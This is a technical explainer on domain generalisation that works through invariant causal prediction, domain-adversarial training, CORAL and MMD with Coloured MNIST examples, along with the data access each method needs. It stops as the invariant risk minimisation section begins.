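# Learning features that stay the same across training domains: domain-adversarial training, invariant risk minimisation and Fishr, and the access to data they need

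## Background: several training domains, one unseen test domain

Domain generalisation means training a model on labelled data from several sources so that it predicts well on a source that contributed no training data. Each source, such as one hospital or one drawing style, is usually called a domain or an environment. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, but in practice they often do not. *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2022) gives the example of networks built to detect Covid-19 from chest scans. Most were useless in clinics because they relied on simple biases in the training data, such as a patient's age or body position.

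*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) distinguishes stable features, which remain predictive in every domain, from shortcuts, which work only under particular training conditions and may fail elsewhere. The standard example comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reduce its training error by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. If the photographs come from two countries, with cows on pasture in 80% of the pictures from one and 90% from the other, the link between cow and pasture is strong in both, but its strength differs. That difference is a clue that pasture is a shortcut, and it is lost when the two collections are shuffled together.

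Several training methods keep the data from each domain separate during training and penalise the model for treating the domains differently, in the hope that whatever holds across the training domains will also hold in the unseen test domain. It is not at all clear that this works. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight alternatives with ordinary training under equal conditions, and none beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

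### Risk, penalty and the common objective

Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization*, define a domain as a joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. Two domains can therefore differ in what the inputs look like, in how the labels relate to the inputs, or in both. The risk of a model f on domain e, written Rₑ(f), is its average loss on examples from that domain.

A model f has two parts. The featuriser φ turns an input into a vector of features, and the classifier w turns that vector into a prediction, so f(x) = w(φ(x)). In a neural network, the classifier is usually the last layer and the featuriser is everything before it.

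Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all the training examples and ignores which domain each one came from. Some authors, including Ramé and colleagues, average the risks of the domains instead. The two versions are equivalent when the domains are equally large. Otherwise, averaging over examples gives a big hospital more weight than a small one.

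The methods that penalise differences between domains share one objective:

L(θ) = (1/|E|) Σₑ Rₑ(θ) + λ · P(θ)

θ stands for all the model's weights, E is the set of training domains, P is the invariance penalty and λ ≥ 0 sets its strength. The penalty grows when a chosen quantity differs between domains. When λ = 0, the objective reduces to ERM. Ramé and colleagues observe that most recent methods differ only in the quantity they match across domains, which may be a property of the features, the predictor or the loss gradients.

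The risk term has to stay in the objective because a model that gives the same output for every input is perfectly invariant but nearly useless. Arjovsky and colleagues make this point with a regression that uses no features. They want to minimise the worst risk over every domain that could arise, but nobody can compute that, so they use a penalty over a handful of training domains as a substitute. Each method therefore relies on a guess about what stays the same between the training domains and the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call these assumptions untestable, and they say the same of ERM's assumption that nothing changes.

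Domain adaptation is an easier task that people often confuse with domain generalisation. In adaptation, unlabelled data from the target domain are available during training, and in some versions a few labelled examples are too. For example, a model for a new hospital might be trained partly on unlabelled scans from that hospital. In generalisation, no data from the hospital are available during training. *Domain Generalizable Continual Learning* (2025) lists a further variant, test-time adaptation, which adjusts the model on the test inputs as they arrive. Some of the penalties come from adaptation, where they compare the training data directly with the target data. In generalisation they can only compare the training domains with one another.

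### Diversity shift and correlation shift

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) separates two ways a test domain can differ from the training data. Diversity shift is a change in what the inputs look like. PACS, a common benchmark, contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes of object. A model trained on the other three styles and tested on sketches encounters lines and textures that were not in its training data. Correlation shift is a change in how strongly a feature is associated with the label. For instance, both colours of ink may occur in every domain, but red goes with one label in training and the other label at test.

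Their formal definition takes a feature z that does not itself determine the label, with density p in training and q at test. Let S be the set of values that occur in only one of the two distributions, and T the set of values that occur in both. Then

D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)·q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. Because of the square root, values that rarely occur in one of the domains count for little. To estimate the two quantities on real data, Ye and colleagues trained a network to tell training examples from test examples, then measured the densities of the features it had learned. Most of the datasets they examined showed mainly one kind of shift. They also found a noticeable correlation shift between ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and ImageNet-V2, a later test set that looks almost identical. *Rethinking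 GA2Ms* (2026) uses the same distinction between diversity shift and correlation shift. It treats diversity shift as a generalisation of the older notion of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the distribution of labels given inputs does not.

### Coloured digits: a worked example

Arjovsky and colleagues built a task called Coloured MNIST in which correlation shift is the whole difficulty. They started from MNIST, a standard set of greyscale handwritten digits, and gave each image a provisional label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that the shape of the digit agrees with the final label 75% of the time. Finally they coloured each image red or green to match its final label, with deliberate errors at a rate that depends on the domain. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training domain,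 80% in the other and only 10% at test. (The version in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison uses other rates, so accuracies from the two are not interchangeable.)

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduce the task to two features, shape and colour, and a label y, all with values of +1 or −1. The product of a feature and the label is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree, so a feature that agrees with the label a fraction p of the time has correlation m = 2p − 1 with it. Shape has m = 0.5 in every domain, while colour has m = 0.8 and 0.6 in the two training domains and −0.8 in the test domain.

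Now take one feature x at a time, predict y by b·x for some number b, and measure the loss by the squared error. Because x² and y² always equal 1, the risk is

R(b) = E[(bx − y)²] = b² − 2bm + 1

The risk is smallest at b = m, where it equals 1 − m². For shape, the best b is 0.5 in every domain, which gives a risk of 0.75. For colour, the best b changes with the domain, from 0.8 in the 90% domain to 0.6 in the 80% domain. ERM minimises the average of the two risks, which gives b = 0.7.

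| | 90% domain | 80% domain | Training average | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour: correlation m | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| Colour: risk at b = 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 2.61 |
| Shape: correlation m | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shape: risk at b = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Predicting from colour gives a much lower average training risk, 0.51 against 0.75. In the test domain its risk rises to 2.61, far worse than the risk of 1 from always predicting zero.

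ERM fails even when it can use both features together. In Kamath and colleagues' analysis of this case, the sign of its prediction still follows colour, so it is wrong 90% of the time at test. Its test risk is 1.97 on the scale of the table (their own loss includes a factor of ½). Actual networks behave much the same way. Arjovsky and colleagues trained one with ERM on the coloured images and measured 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% at test. An otherwise ordinary network given only greyscale images reached 73.0% at test, close to the 75% that the label noise allows.

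In the combined training data, colour is right 85% of the time and the other cue is right 75% of the time, with no sign that colour is unreliable. Only the split into domains shows that colour's accuracy varies, and the variation is small. Applied to colour alone, the formula for D_cor gives 0.1 between the two training domains and 0.75 between the combined training data and the test domain. A penalty therefore has to treat a small difference between training domains as a sign of a much larger one at test time.

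Suppose the penalty is zero for the shape model and some positive value P for the colour model. The colour model's average risk is lower by 0.24, so the objective favours the shape model once λP exceeds 0.24. This threshold is rough, because shrinking b can also lower the colour model's penalty. But if that penalty vanishes only at b = 0, where the risk is 1, the shape model has the lower objective for any large enough λ. This result depends on choosing a quantity that differs between domains for the colour model and agrees for the shape model.

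### Invariant causal prediction

Researchers used stability across domains to select features before these penalties existed. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015; journal version 2016) starts from the fact that the distribution of a target variable given all of its direct causes stays the same when someone intervenes on other variables in the system, including those causes, but not on the target itself. This can fail if we leave out one of the direct causes or condition on an effect of the target.

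Their procedure uses this property to test each possible set of input variables. It keeps a set if the target's distribution given that set is the same in every environment, then reports the variables common to all the sets it kept. With high probability, every variable it reports is a direct cause of the target. In data from gene-knockout experiments, for example, the activity of one gene varied more in the knockout samples than in the ordinary ones, so the empty set failed. Given the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer significant, so the set containing only that gene passed.

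The guarantee makes the method cautious. If all the environments are identical, every set may pass, and the data cannot be used to distinguish between them. On the coloured digits, the procedure would report no causes. Shape alone passes the test, while colour fails both alone and together with shape. But the empty set also passes, because half of the labels are positive in each domain, and it shares no variables with {shape}. In their simulations, Arjovsky and colleagues likewise found that the method tended to reject most of the candidate variables.

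They also had other reasons to look for a different method. This one assumes a meaningful causal graph among the observed variables, which is awkward when those variables are pixels. The version they discuss is also linear, and its computation time grows exponentially with the number of variables. The penalty methods still look for a relation that holds in every environment, but instead of searching through subsets of variables, they use gradient descent to adjust a featuriser until some chosen quantity agrees across environments. They lose the statistical guarantee that the search provided.

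### Pooled, simultaneous and sequential access

A penalty that compares domains needs suitable access to their data as well as labelled examples. Pooled access means that someone can read all the domains' raw data in one place. Simultaneous access means that the training procedure can evaluate every domain at the same model weights in the same step, wherever the data are kept. Sequential access means that the domains arrive one after another and the earlier data are no longer available.

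Most experiments have both pooled and simultaneous access, so researchers don't need to distinguish them. In the software that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote for their comparison, each update takes a list of small batches, one from every training domain. The phrase "joint access" covers either arrangement, but it is possible to have one without the other. Hospitals could have simultaneous access without pooled access if privacy rules forbid them to put patients' scans in a common store. In the running example, a central server could likewise send b = 0.7 to both training domains and receive their colour risks, 0.37 and 0.65, which reveal the gap without any images being shared. Conversely, an archive may hold every image in one place after someone has removed the record of where each came from. The data are then pooled, but no one can evaluate the domains separately.

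The risks must be compared at the same weights. Shape has the same relation to the label in both training domains, but its risk is 0.75 at b = 0.5 and 0.91 at b = 0.9. If two sites reported risks from different copies of the model, a stable feature would look unstable. This problem can arise in federated learning, where each site trains its own copy on local data and sends only the parameters to a server, which combines them and returns the result. Palakkadavath, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Domain Generalization with Latent Space Inversion*, argue that the lack of centralised data prevents the standard techniques for enforcing invariance. That seems too strong for a penalty that needs one number from each site, but more plausible for one that compares whole distributions of features. They also warn that shared statistics can leak information about the underlying data, so even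 simultaneous access may reduce privacy.

Training is harder when the domains arrive one after another. Alesiani, Yu and Niepert (2023), in *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that invariant risk minimisation and its extensions assume that all environments are available at once, and they describe hospitals whose records reach a shared model in turn. Continual learning research calls a similar setting domain-incremental learning, in which the task and the labels stay fixed while the data distribution changes from one domain to the next. The usual aim in that setting, according to *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026), is to stay accurate on all the domains seen so far, whereas domain generalisation aims for accuracy on an unseen domain.

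In the running example, training on the 90% domain alone brings the colour model to b = 0.8, and training next on the 80% domain moves it to 0.6. By then the first domain's images are gone, so its risk at b = 0.6 can't be measured directly. The trainer could still calculate it from a saved value of m = 0.8, because for one fixed feature m determines the risk at every b. A neural network has no such simple summary, because its featuriser keeps changing after the old data are gone.

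## Domain-adversarial training and CORAL: making features look alike in every domain

One family of penalties compares the distributions of a network's features across domains. If the features have the same distribution for photographs as for sketches, the classifier receives similar inputs from both, and one might expect it to be about as accurate on both. Domain-adversarial training, CORAL and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) all follow this idea but measure the gap between distributions differently. They come from domain adaptation, with one labelled source domain and one unlabelled target domain, and the theory is easiest to follow in that setting.

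### The Ben-David bound

Shai Ben-David and colleagues supplied the theory in two papers, from 2006 and 2010. They proved an upper limit on a classifier's error in the target domain. In the form that Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) use in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, and leaving out a term for finite samples, it is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + β

Here h is any classifier from some chosen set H, and ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the fractions of source and target examples that it gets wrong. The term β is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier in H can reach. The divergence d(S, T) measures how differently pairs of classifiers behave in the two domains:

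d(S, T) = 2 max |P_S(h₁ ≠ h₂) − P_T(h₁ ≠ h₂)|

The maximum runs over all pairs h₁, h₂ in H.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the lowest total error. Whenever h is wrong on a target example, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + P_T(h ≠ h*). The rate of disagreement in the target domain exceeds the rate in the source domain by at most ½d, by the definition of d. When h and h* disagree on a source example, at least one of them is wrong because there is only one right answer, so P_S(h ≠ h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

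The source error is easy to measure. The divergence looks harder, since it involves a maximum over all pairs of classifiers, but a domain classifier can estimate a close relative of it. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, use the simpler H-divergence, which asks how much more often one classifier outputs 1 in one domain than in the other:

d_H(S, T) = 2 max |P_S(h = 1) − P_T(h = 1)|

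A classifier that outputs 1 for most target examples and 0 for most source examples is a domain classifier. To estimate the divergence, one can therefore label every source example 0 and every target example 1, train a classifier on half of this dataset, and measure its error ε on the other half. The estimate is 2(1 − 2ε), which Ben-David and colleagues called the proxy A-distance. It is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance (ε = 0.5), 1 when ε = 0.25, and at its maximum of 2 when the classifier is perfect. This method needs no task labels for the target examples. The estimate depends on the domain classifier, because a weak one may miss differences that a stronger one would find. Ganin and Lempitsky note that, to cover the divergence in the bound above, the domain classifier must be flexible enough to represent the disagreement between any two label classifiers.

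Measuring β requires labels from the target domain. Papers on domain adaptation often treat it as a small constant, which is reasonable when the inputs are fixed but much less so when training changes the features.

### Domain-adversarial training step by step

The bound suggests looking for features that give a low source error and from which no classifier can recognise the domain. Ganin and colleagues train a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) to learn features that jointly meet both conditions. It consists of a featuriser with weights θ_f, a classifier with weights θ_y that predicts the label from the features, and a domain classifier with weights θ_d that predicts the domain from the same features. The domain classifier is used only during training.

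Let L_y be the loss of the label classifier on the source examples, and L_d the loss of the domain classifier on examples from both domains. The objective is

E(θ_f, θ_y, θ_d) = L_y(θ_f, θ_y) − λ L_d(θ_f, θ_d)

The goal of training is a saddle point where θ_f and θ_y minimise E while θ_d maximises it. L_d has a minus sign in E, so maximising E over θ_d makes the domain classifier as accurate as possible. Minimising E over θ_f pushes the featuriser's weights towards a low label loss and a high domain loss.

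One training step in the image experiments goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of 128 images, half from the labelled source domain and half from the unlabelled target domain.
2. Compute the features of all 128 images at the current weights.
3. Compute L_y from the 64 source images and their labels.
4. Compute L_d from all 128 images and their domains.
5. Update the three sets of weights, with learning rate μ:

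θ_y ← θ_y − μ ∂L_y/∂θ_y

θ_d ← θ_d − μ ∂L_d/∂θ_d

θ_f ← θ_f − μ (∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_f)

The only unusual part is the minus sign before λ in the last line. With a plus sign, the featuriser would learn to make the domains easier to tell apart. Ganin and Lempitsky obtained the minus sign by placing a gradient reversal layer between the featuriser and the domain classifier. This layer leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. Ordinary gradient descent on L_y + L_d then carries out all three updates, so the method needs only a few extra lines of code in a standard deep learning library.

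For example, if a target image has a single feature z = 2 and the domain classifier computes the probability of "target" as 1/(1 + e^(−uz)) with u = 1, the probability is 0.88. The gradient of the domain loss is about −0.24 with respect to u and −0.12 with respect to z. Gradient descent raises u, which makes the domain classifier more confident. Without the reversal layer, it would also raise z and make the image easier to recognise as a target image. With the layer and λ = 1, the featuriser receives a gradient of +0.12 instead, so the update lowers z.

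Early in training, the domain classifier is poor and its gradients are mostly noise. Ganin and colleagues therefore started the featuriser's λ at 0 and raised it towards 1 with the schedule 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the fraction of training completed. With this schedule, λ reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 by halfway. The updates are not guaranteed to settle at a saddle point, and training can become unstable when the penalty is large.

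### The original experiments

All the original tests of DANN were domain adaptation. Ganin and colleagues' main image results, as accuracy in the target domain, were:

| Source → target | Trained on source only | DANN | Trained on labelled target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M (digits blended with colour photographs) | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| Synthetic numbers → SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
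| SVHN → MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
| Synthetic signs → GTSRB (photographed traffic signs) | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |

These gains are large, but DANN came close to the accuracy of training on labelled target data only on the synthetic numbers. From MNIST to SVHN, it did not improve on the unadapted network's accuracy of roughly 25%. On Office, a set of photographs of 31 kinds of object, DANN raised accuracy from 64.2% to 73.0% when the source was Amazon product pictures and the target was webcam pictures. The gain was 0.3 points between pictures from a good camera and pictures from a webcam, where the unadapted network already reached 96.1%.

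The sentiment experiments showed much smaller gains. Ganin and colleagues used Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, and trained on one product type to predict whether reviews of another were favourable. Each of the twelve tasks had 2,000 labelled source reviews and 2,000 unlabelled target reviews. DANN beat an otherwise identical network on nine tasks, tied on one and lost on two, but its average accuracy was only 76.3%, against 76.1% for the other network.

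Ganin and colleagues then repeated the twelve tasks on features from a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct an input from a corrupted copy. The ordinary network's average rose to 80.3% and DANN's to 81.3%. The autoencoder's features had a larger proxy distance between domains than the raw reviews did, so most of the improvement came from a change that made the domains easier to tell apart. They acknowledge that this seems to contradict the theory, but the theory allows it, because the source error or β may have fallen by more than the divergence rose. The result does mean that a small divergence is a poor guide to which features will transfer.

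In the sentiment tasks, Ganin and colleagues used target data even to choose the settings. They trained a classifier on the source, used it to label the target reviews, and then trained a second classifier in the reverse direction on those labels. They kept the settings for which the second classifier did best on held-out source reviews. This method can't be used in domain generalisation, where there is no target data to label.

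### Several labelled domains, and the class-conditional variant

When DANN is used for domain generalisation, its domain classifier predicts which training domain an example came from, rather than whether it is from the source or target. Every training domain has labels, so L_y covers all of them. *Domain Generalization for Activity Recognition via Adaptive Feature Fusion* (2022) describes a version with a separate domain classifier for each pair of domains, or K(K − 1)/2 classifiers for K domains, and calls it inefficient. A single domain classifier with K outputs avoids this problem.

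If the K domains contribute equally and their features have the same distribution, the best possible K-output domain classifier gives each domain a probability of 1/K, for an average log loss of log K. If the distributions differ, the best possible classifier has a lower loss. The reduction equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the K distributions, which is zero only if they are identical. DANN's penalty P in the common objective is a network's estimate of this divergence, up to a constant.

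The bound offers much less support here than in adaptation, because the penalty can only reduce the divergence among the training domains. A network might produce indistinguishable features for photographs, art and cartoons but quite different ones for sketches. Generalising from the training domains to the test domain would be safe if the test inputs were a mixture of inputs from the training domains, but that is a strong assumption. The feature-fusion paper also objects that DANN discards features specific to one domain that could help with generalisation.

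The class-conditional variant, CDANN (C-DANN in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz), matches the distribution of features separately for each label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe the aim as making P(φ(X) | Y = y) the same in every domain for every y. One way to do this is to give the domain classifier the true label along with the features. If 80% of the positive scans come from one hospital, the domain classifier can use the label to help predict the hospital, and the featuriser can't change that. It can only remove what the features reveal about the hospital beyond what the label already does. Class-conditional matching needs labels in every domain, which are available in domain generalisation. Unsupervised adaptation has no labels for the target domain, so it would have to use predicted ones.

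### CORAL and maximum mean discrepancy

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, does without a domain classifier and compares simple statistics of the features. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, define the loss between a source and a target domain as

L_CORAL = (1/4d²) ‖C_S − C_T‖²

where d is the number of features, C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices of the features in the two domains, and the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. The training procedure computes the matrices from the current batch, and the loss has an ordinary gradient, so there is no saddle point to find. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) uses the same formula for features of radiation spectra.

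Sun and Saenko tested the CORAL loss on all six source–target pairs of the Office data. Average accuracy was 72.1%, compared with 70.1% for the same network without adaptation. When they trained on the Amazon-to-webcam pair without the loss, the distance between the source and target covariances grew to at least 100 times its value with the loss.

Sun and Saenko's loss compares one labelled batch with one unlabelled batch. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) explains that later work on generalisation groups the examples by domain and compares all the groups. The version in *Simple Domain Generalization Methods are Strong Baselines for Open Domain Generalization* (2023) averages the squared difference in covariance over all pairs of training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also match the means.

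A small example shows what the covariances add. Suppose a featuriser outputs two features. In domain A, half of the examples have the values (1, 1) and half have (−1, −1). In domain B, half have (1, −1) and half have (−1, 1). Each feature taken alone is +1 half of the time in both domains, and both means are (0, 0), so a penalty on the means finds no difference. The covariance matrices are

C_A = [1, 1; 1, 1]  C_B = [1, −1; −1, 1]  C_A − C_B = [0, 2; 2, 0]

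with a semicolon between rows. The squared entries of the difference add up to 8, and multiplying by 1/(4 · 2²) gives a CORAL loss of 0.5. If the featuriser drops either of the two features, the loss falls to zero.

CORAL does not detect differences between domains that leave means and covariances unchanged, a limit that *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges. For example, a single feature might be +1 or −1 with equal probability in one domain, while in the other it is 0 with probability 3/4 and +2 or −2 with probability 1/8 each. The feature has mean 0 and variance 1 in both domains, so the CORAL loss is zero, yet a domain classifier could separate the domains perfectly by checking whether the value is ±1.

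MMD can detect such differences. It compares averages of a similarity function k, called a kernel:

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are independent draws of the features from one domain, and b and b′ from the other. The result is positive if examples are more similar to others from their own domain than to those from the other domain. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²), for which MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With σ = 1, MMD² is 0.75 in the two-feature example and 0.15 in the single-feature example that CORAL misses. Sun and Saenko point out that CORAL resembles MMD with a polynomial kernel. In the two-feature example, for instance, the kernel k(a, b) = (a·b)² gives 8, the same as the sum of squares above.

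The Gaussian MMD's sensitivity to every difference can also make it a poor guide to whether transfer will work. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) compares two adaptation problems. In the first, the source data cover every region where target examples occur, so a classifier can in principle learn all it needs from the source. In the second, much of the target lies outside the regions the source covers. The Gaussian MMD is smaller in the second problem, although only the first is certain to be solvable. Transfer depends on the source covering the target and doesn't require the two to have equal densities.

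CORAL also depends on the scale of the features. If the featuriser divides all its outputs by 10 and the classifier multiplies its weights by 10, the predictions stay the same but the CORAL loss falls by a factor of 10,000. Sun and Saenko avoided this by applying the loss to the last layer, where the outputs are the class scores. When the loss is applied to an earlier layer, rescaling alone can lower it, so a falling CORAL loss doesn't by itself show that the domains have become more alike.

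### When the domains have different shares of each label

Suppose half of the scans at one hospital are positive and 90% at another. If the features have exactly the same distribution at both hospitals, no classifier that uses only these features can be accurate at both.

The proof takes only a few lines. The classifier sees identically distributed features, so it predicts "positive" at the same rate q in both hospitals. If a fraction p of the scans at a hospital are truly positive, the classifier must be wrong on at least |q − p| of them, because each correct prediction contributes equally to both rates. The two error rates therefore satisfy

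ε₁ + ε₂ ≥ |q − 0.5| + |q − 0.9| ≥ 0.4

This holds for any network and any amount of data. The classifier might be perfect at the first hospital and wrong on 40% of scans at the second, or wrong on 20% at each, but its two error rates must add up to at least 40%. Features that identify the disease perfectly must be distributed differently at the two hospitals, because the disease is more common at one of them. A strong matching penalty removes this difference, and with it the information needed to identify the disease perfectly.

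Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a general version for features that match only approximately:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (D_Y − D_Z)²

D_Y is the distance between the label distributions of the two domains, and D_Z is the distance between their feature distributions. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, defined as the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits. The result applies when D_Y ≥ D_Z. The proof also compares true labels with predicted labels in each domain, and then predictions across domains. Predictions cannot differ more between domains than the features that produce them.

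For shares of 0.5 and 0.9 and perfectly matched features, this formula gives a bound of only 0.07, much weaker than the 0.4 from the direct argument. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always tight. The direct argument also extends to imperfect matching. Let t be the largest difference between the two domains in the probability of any set of feature values. The rates of positive predictions can then differ by at most t, so the errors in the two domains add up to at least 0.4 − t, and both can be zero only if t is at least 0.4.

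Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on four adaptation tasks between digit datasets with different label proportions. Target accuracy rose quickly, in fewer than 10 iterations, and then declined gradually while source accuracy kept improving. They read this as support for the theorem, but some of the decline may be overfitting to the source. Ganin and colleagues saw a slight decline of the same kind on Office, and it was much more apparent when they switched the domain classifier off.

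The experiment by Johansson and colleagues is more convincing because they varied the label proportions directly. They kept MNIST as the source and removed digit classes from the target one at a time. DANN's target error grew steadily, even though the source still contained every digit class in the target and training on the source alone should have worked well. With MNIST-M as the target, DANN helped when the label proportions were similar, but lost its advantage over source-only training as they diverged. Retraining only the classifier on target labels, with DANN's features fixed, restored almost all of the accuracy. The features still contained the information about the digits, but matching had apparently placed some target digits in regions that the source classifier assigned to other digits.

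*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods of this kind are "fundamentally flawed when label distributions differ". That is a fair criticism for domain adaptation. Domain generalisation has a partial remedy, because every training domain has labels. The trainer can draw batches with the same share of each label from every domain, which removes the conflict between the training domains. Class-conditional matching also removes it. A feature that always equals the label has the same distribution given the label at both hospitals, so it incurs no penalty, even if their shares of positive scans differ.

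### Why matching cannot detect the colour shortcut

Matching features can do harm even when the label proportions are equal across domains. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and the target inputs between 1 and 2. The label is 1 when x lies between −½ and 3/2, so half of the labels are positive in each domain and one classifier can label every input correctly. Suppose the featuriser adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs. The features then match perfectly, with both domains spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the labels are opposite. Every classifier's source and target errors now add up to exactly 1, so β has risen from 0 to 1. Johansson and colleagues prove more generally that replacing the inputs with features can never raise the divergence or lower β.

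With labels in both domains, that featuriser's failure would show up in the risk term. The risk term cannot reveal a feature that works in all the training domains but fails in the test domain, as colour does on the coloured digits. In every domain, half of the labels are positive and colour mismatches the label equally often for positive and negative labels, so half of the images are red and half are green. A domain classifier that receives only the colour is therefore right half of the time. With colour coded as ±1, its mean is 0 and its variance is 1 in every domain, so CORAL and MMD are also zero. Shape isn't penalised either, because the digits come from the same collection. The choice between the two features therefore depends on the training risk, which is lower for colour (0.51) than for shape (0.75) in the squared-error version of the task.

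The bound still holds here, but it offers no protection. With the combined training data as the source, predicting from colour has a source error of 0.15 and a divergence of 0. The lowest total error of any colour rule on training and test data, β, is 0.95, so the bound on the test error is 1.10. For shape, the three terms are 0.25, 0 and 0.5, which gives a bound of 0.75. Only β is lower for shape, and it depends on test labels.

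Matching can even make the result worse. The product of shape and colour averages 0.4 in the 90% domain and 0.3 in the 80% domain, because colour agrees with the label more often in the former. A featuriser that keeps both features therefore has slightly different covariances in the two domains, and a CORAL loss of 0.00125. It can bring this to zero by dropping either feature, and dropping shape costs less training risk. In the squared-error model, a strong enough penalty would replace a predictor that uses both, with a test risk of 1.97, by one that uses colour alone, with a test risk of 2.61. (This assumes that the featuriser either keeps a feature or drops it entirely.)

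Class-conditional matching can detect the colour shortcut because the relationship between colour and label differs between domains. Suppose red is associated with positive labels, and 90% of positive images are red in one domain and 80% in the other. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both. A penalty on differences within each class therefore discourages the model from using colour but not from using shape.

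The signal is weak, though. A domain classifier that knows the label and the colour can assign red positive images to the 90% domain and green ones to the 80% domain, but it will be right just 55% of the time. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.010 in the natural-log units of the usual classification loss. Relying on shape alone raises the average training loss by about 0.21 in the same units, so the objective favours shape only when λ is above about 20. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a default of 1 for DANN and CDANN and searched between 0.01 and 100. Their version of Coloured MNIST has different colour rates and so a different threshold, but the calculation suggests that CDANN may correctly penalise colour and still use it at an ordinary setting of λ.

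Class-conditional matching also suits only some problems. In *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, Wang and Veitch (2022) derive the appropriate form of matching from the causes behind the data. They assume that a hidden factor, such as the lighting in a clinic, affects the input but not the label, and that its association with the label varies between domains. If the label is a cause of the input, as when eye disease changes a photograph of the retina, features unaffected by the hidden factor have the same distribution given the label in every domain, so class-conditional matching is appropriate.

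Their example for unconditional matching is predicting whether readers will find a product review helpful. Cheerful people may write in a more upbeat style and also be readier to call a review helpful, and their numbers may vary between books and electronics. Here the features unaffected by mood have the same overall distribution across products. When the stable features are causes of the label, neither kind of matching is appropriate. Instead, the distribution of the label given those features stays the same, as in invariant causal prediction. If smoking is more common among one hospital's patients, it will also be more common among those with lung disease there, even if smoking carries the same risk everywhere. A class-conditional penalty would then discourage the model from using smoking as a feature, even though it causes the disease.

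Wang and Veitch warn that the wrong form of matching can increase a model's dependence on the hidden factor. They argue that in many benchmark tasks the label causes the inputs, and that this explains why the 2020 paper on conditional matching found consistent gains over unconditional matching. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after the results were known. Choosing the right form requires some knowledge of how the data arose, which the penalty cannot provide.

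### What one training step needs

All of these methods need simultaneous access, with a batch from every training domain in each step, but they differ in what they must combine across domains. DANN must train one domain classifier on features from all the domains and pass its gradients back to the featuriser. CDANN also needs the class labels, and rare classes are a difficulty because a batch may not include them. For example, a batch of 32 images from the DomainNet benchmark leaves out most of its 345 classes. MMD compares individual examples across domains, so the usual calculation requires each example's feature vector.

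CORAL needs only a mean and a covariance matrix from each domain. For a ResNet-50 image network with 2,048 features, these contain about 2.1 million numbers per domain, which is a lot to send at every training step but doesn't include any individual image or its features. In federated training, there is still the question of whether sites can exchange such summaries safely. The covariance matrices are also noisy when computed from small batches. With 32 images, the matrix has a rank of at most 31, and two batches from the same domain would have a CORAL loss well above zero.

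None of the penalties works as intended if the domains arrive one at a time. A domain classifier trained on batches from a single domain can reach a low loss by predicting that domain for every input, and its gradients then carry no information about how the domains differ. CORAL could compare the current batch with a covariance matrix saved from an earlier domain, but that matrix would go out of date as the featuriser changed.

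## Invariant risk minimisation: one classifier that is best in every domain

Unconditional feature matching fails to detect the colour shortcut because it does not use the labels. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead compares the relationship between features and labels across domains. It searches for features on which a single classifier has the lowest possible risk in every training domain.

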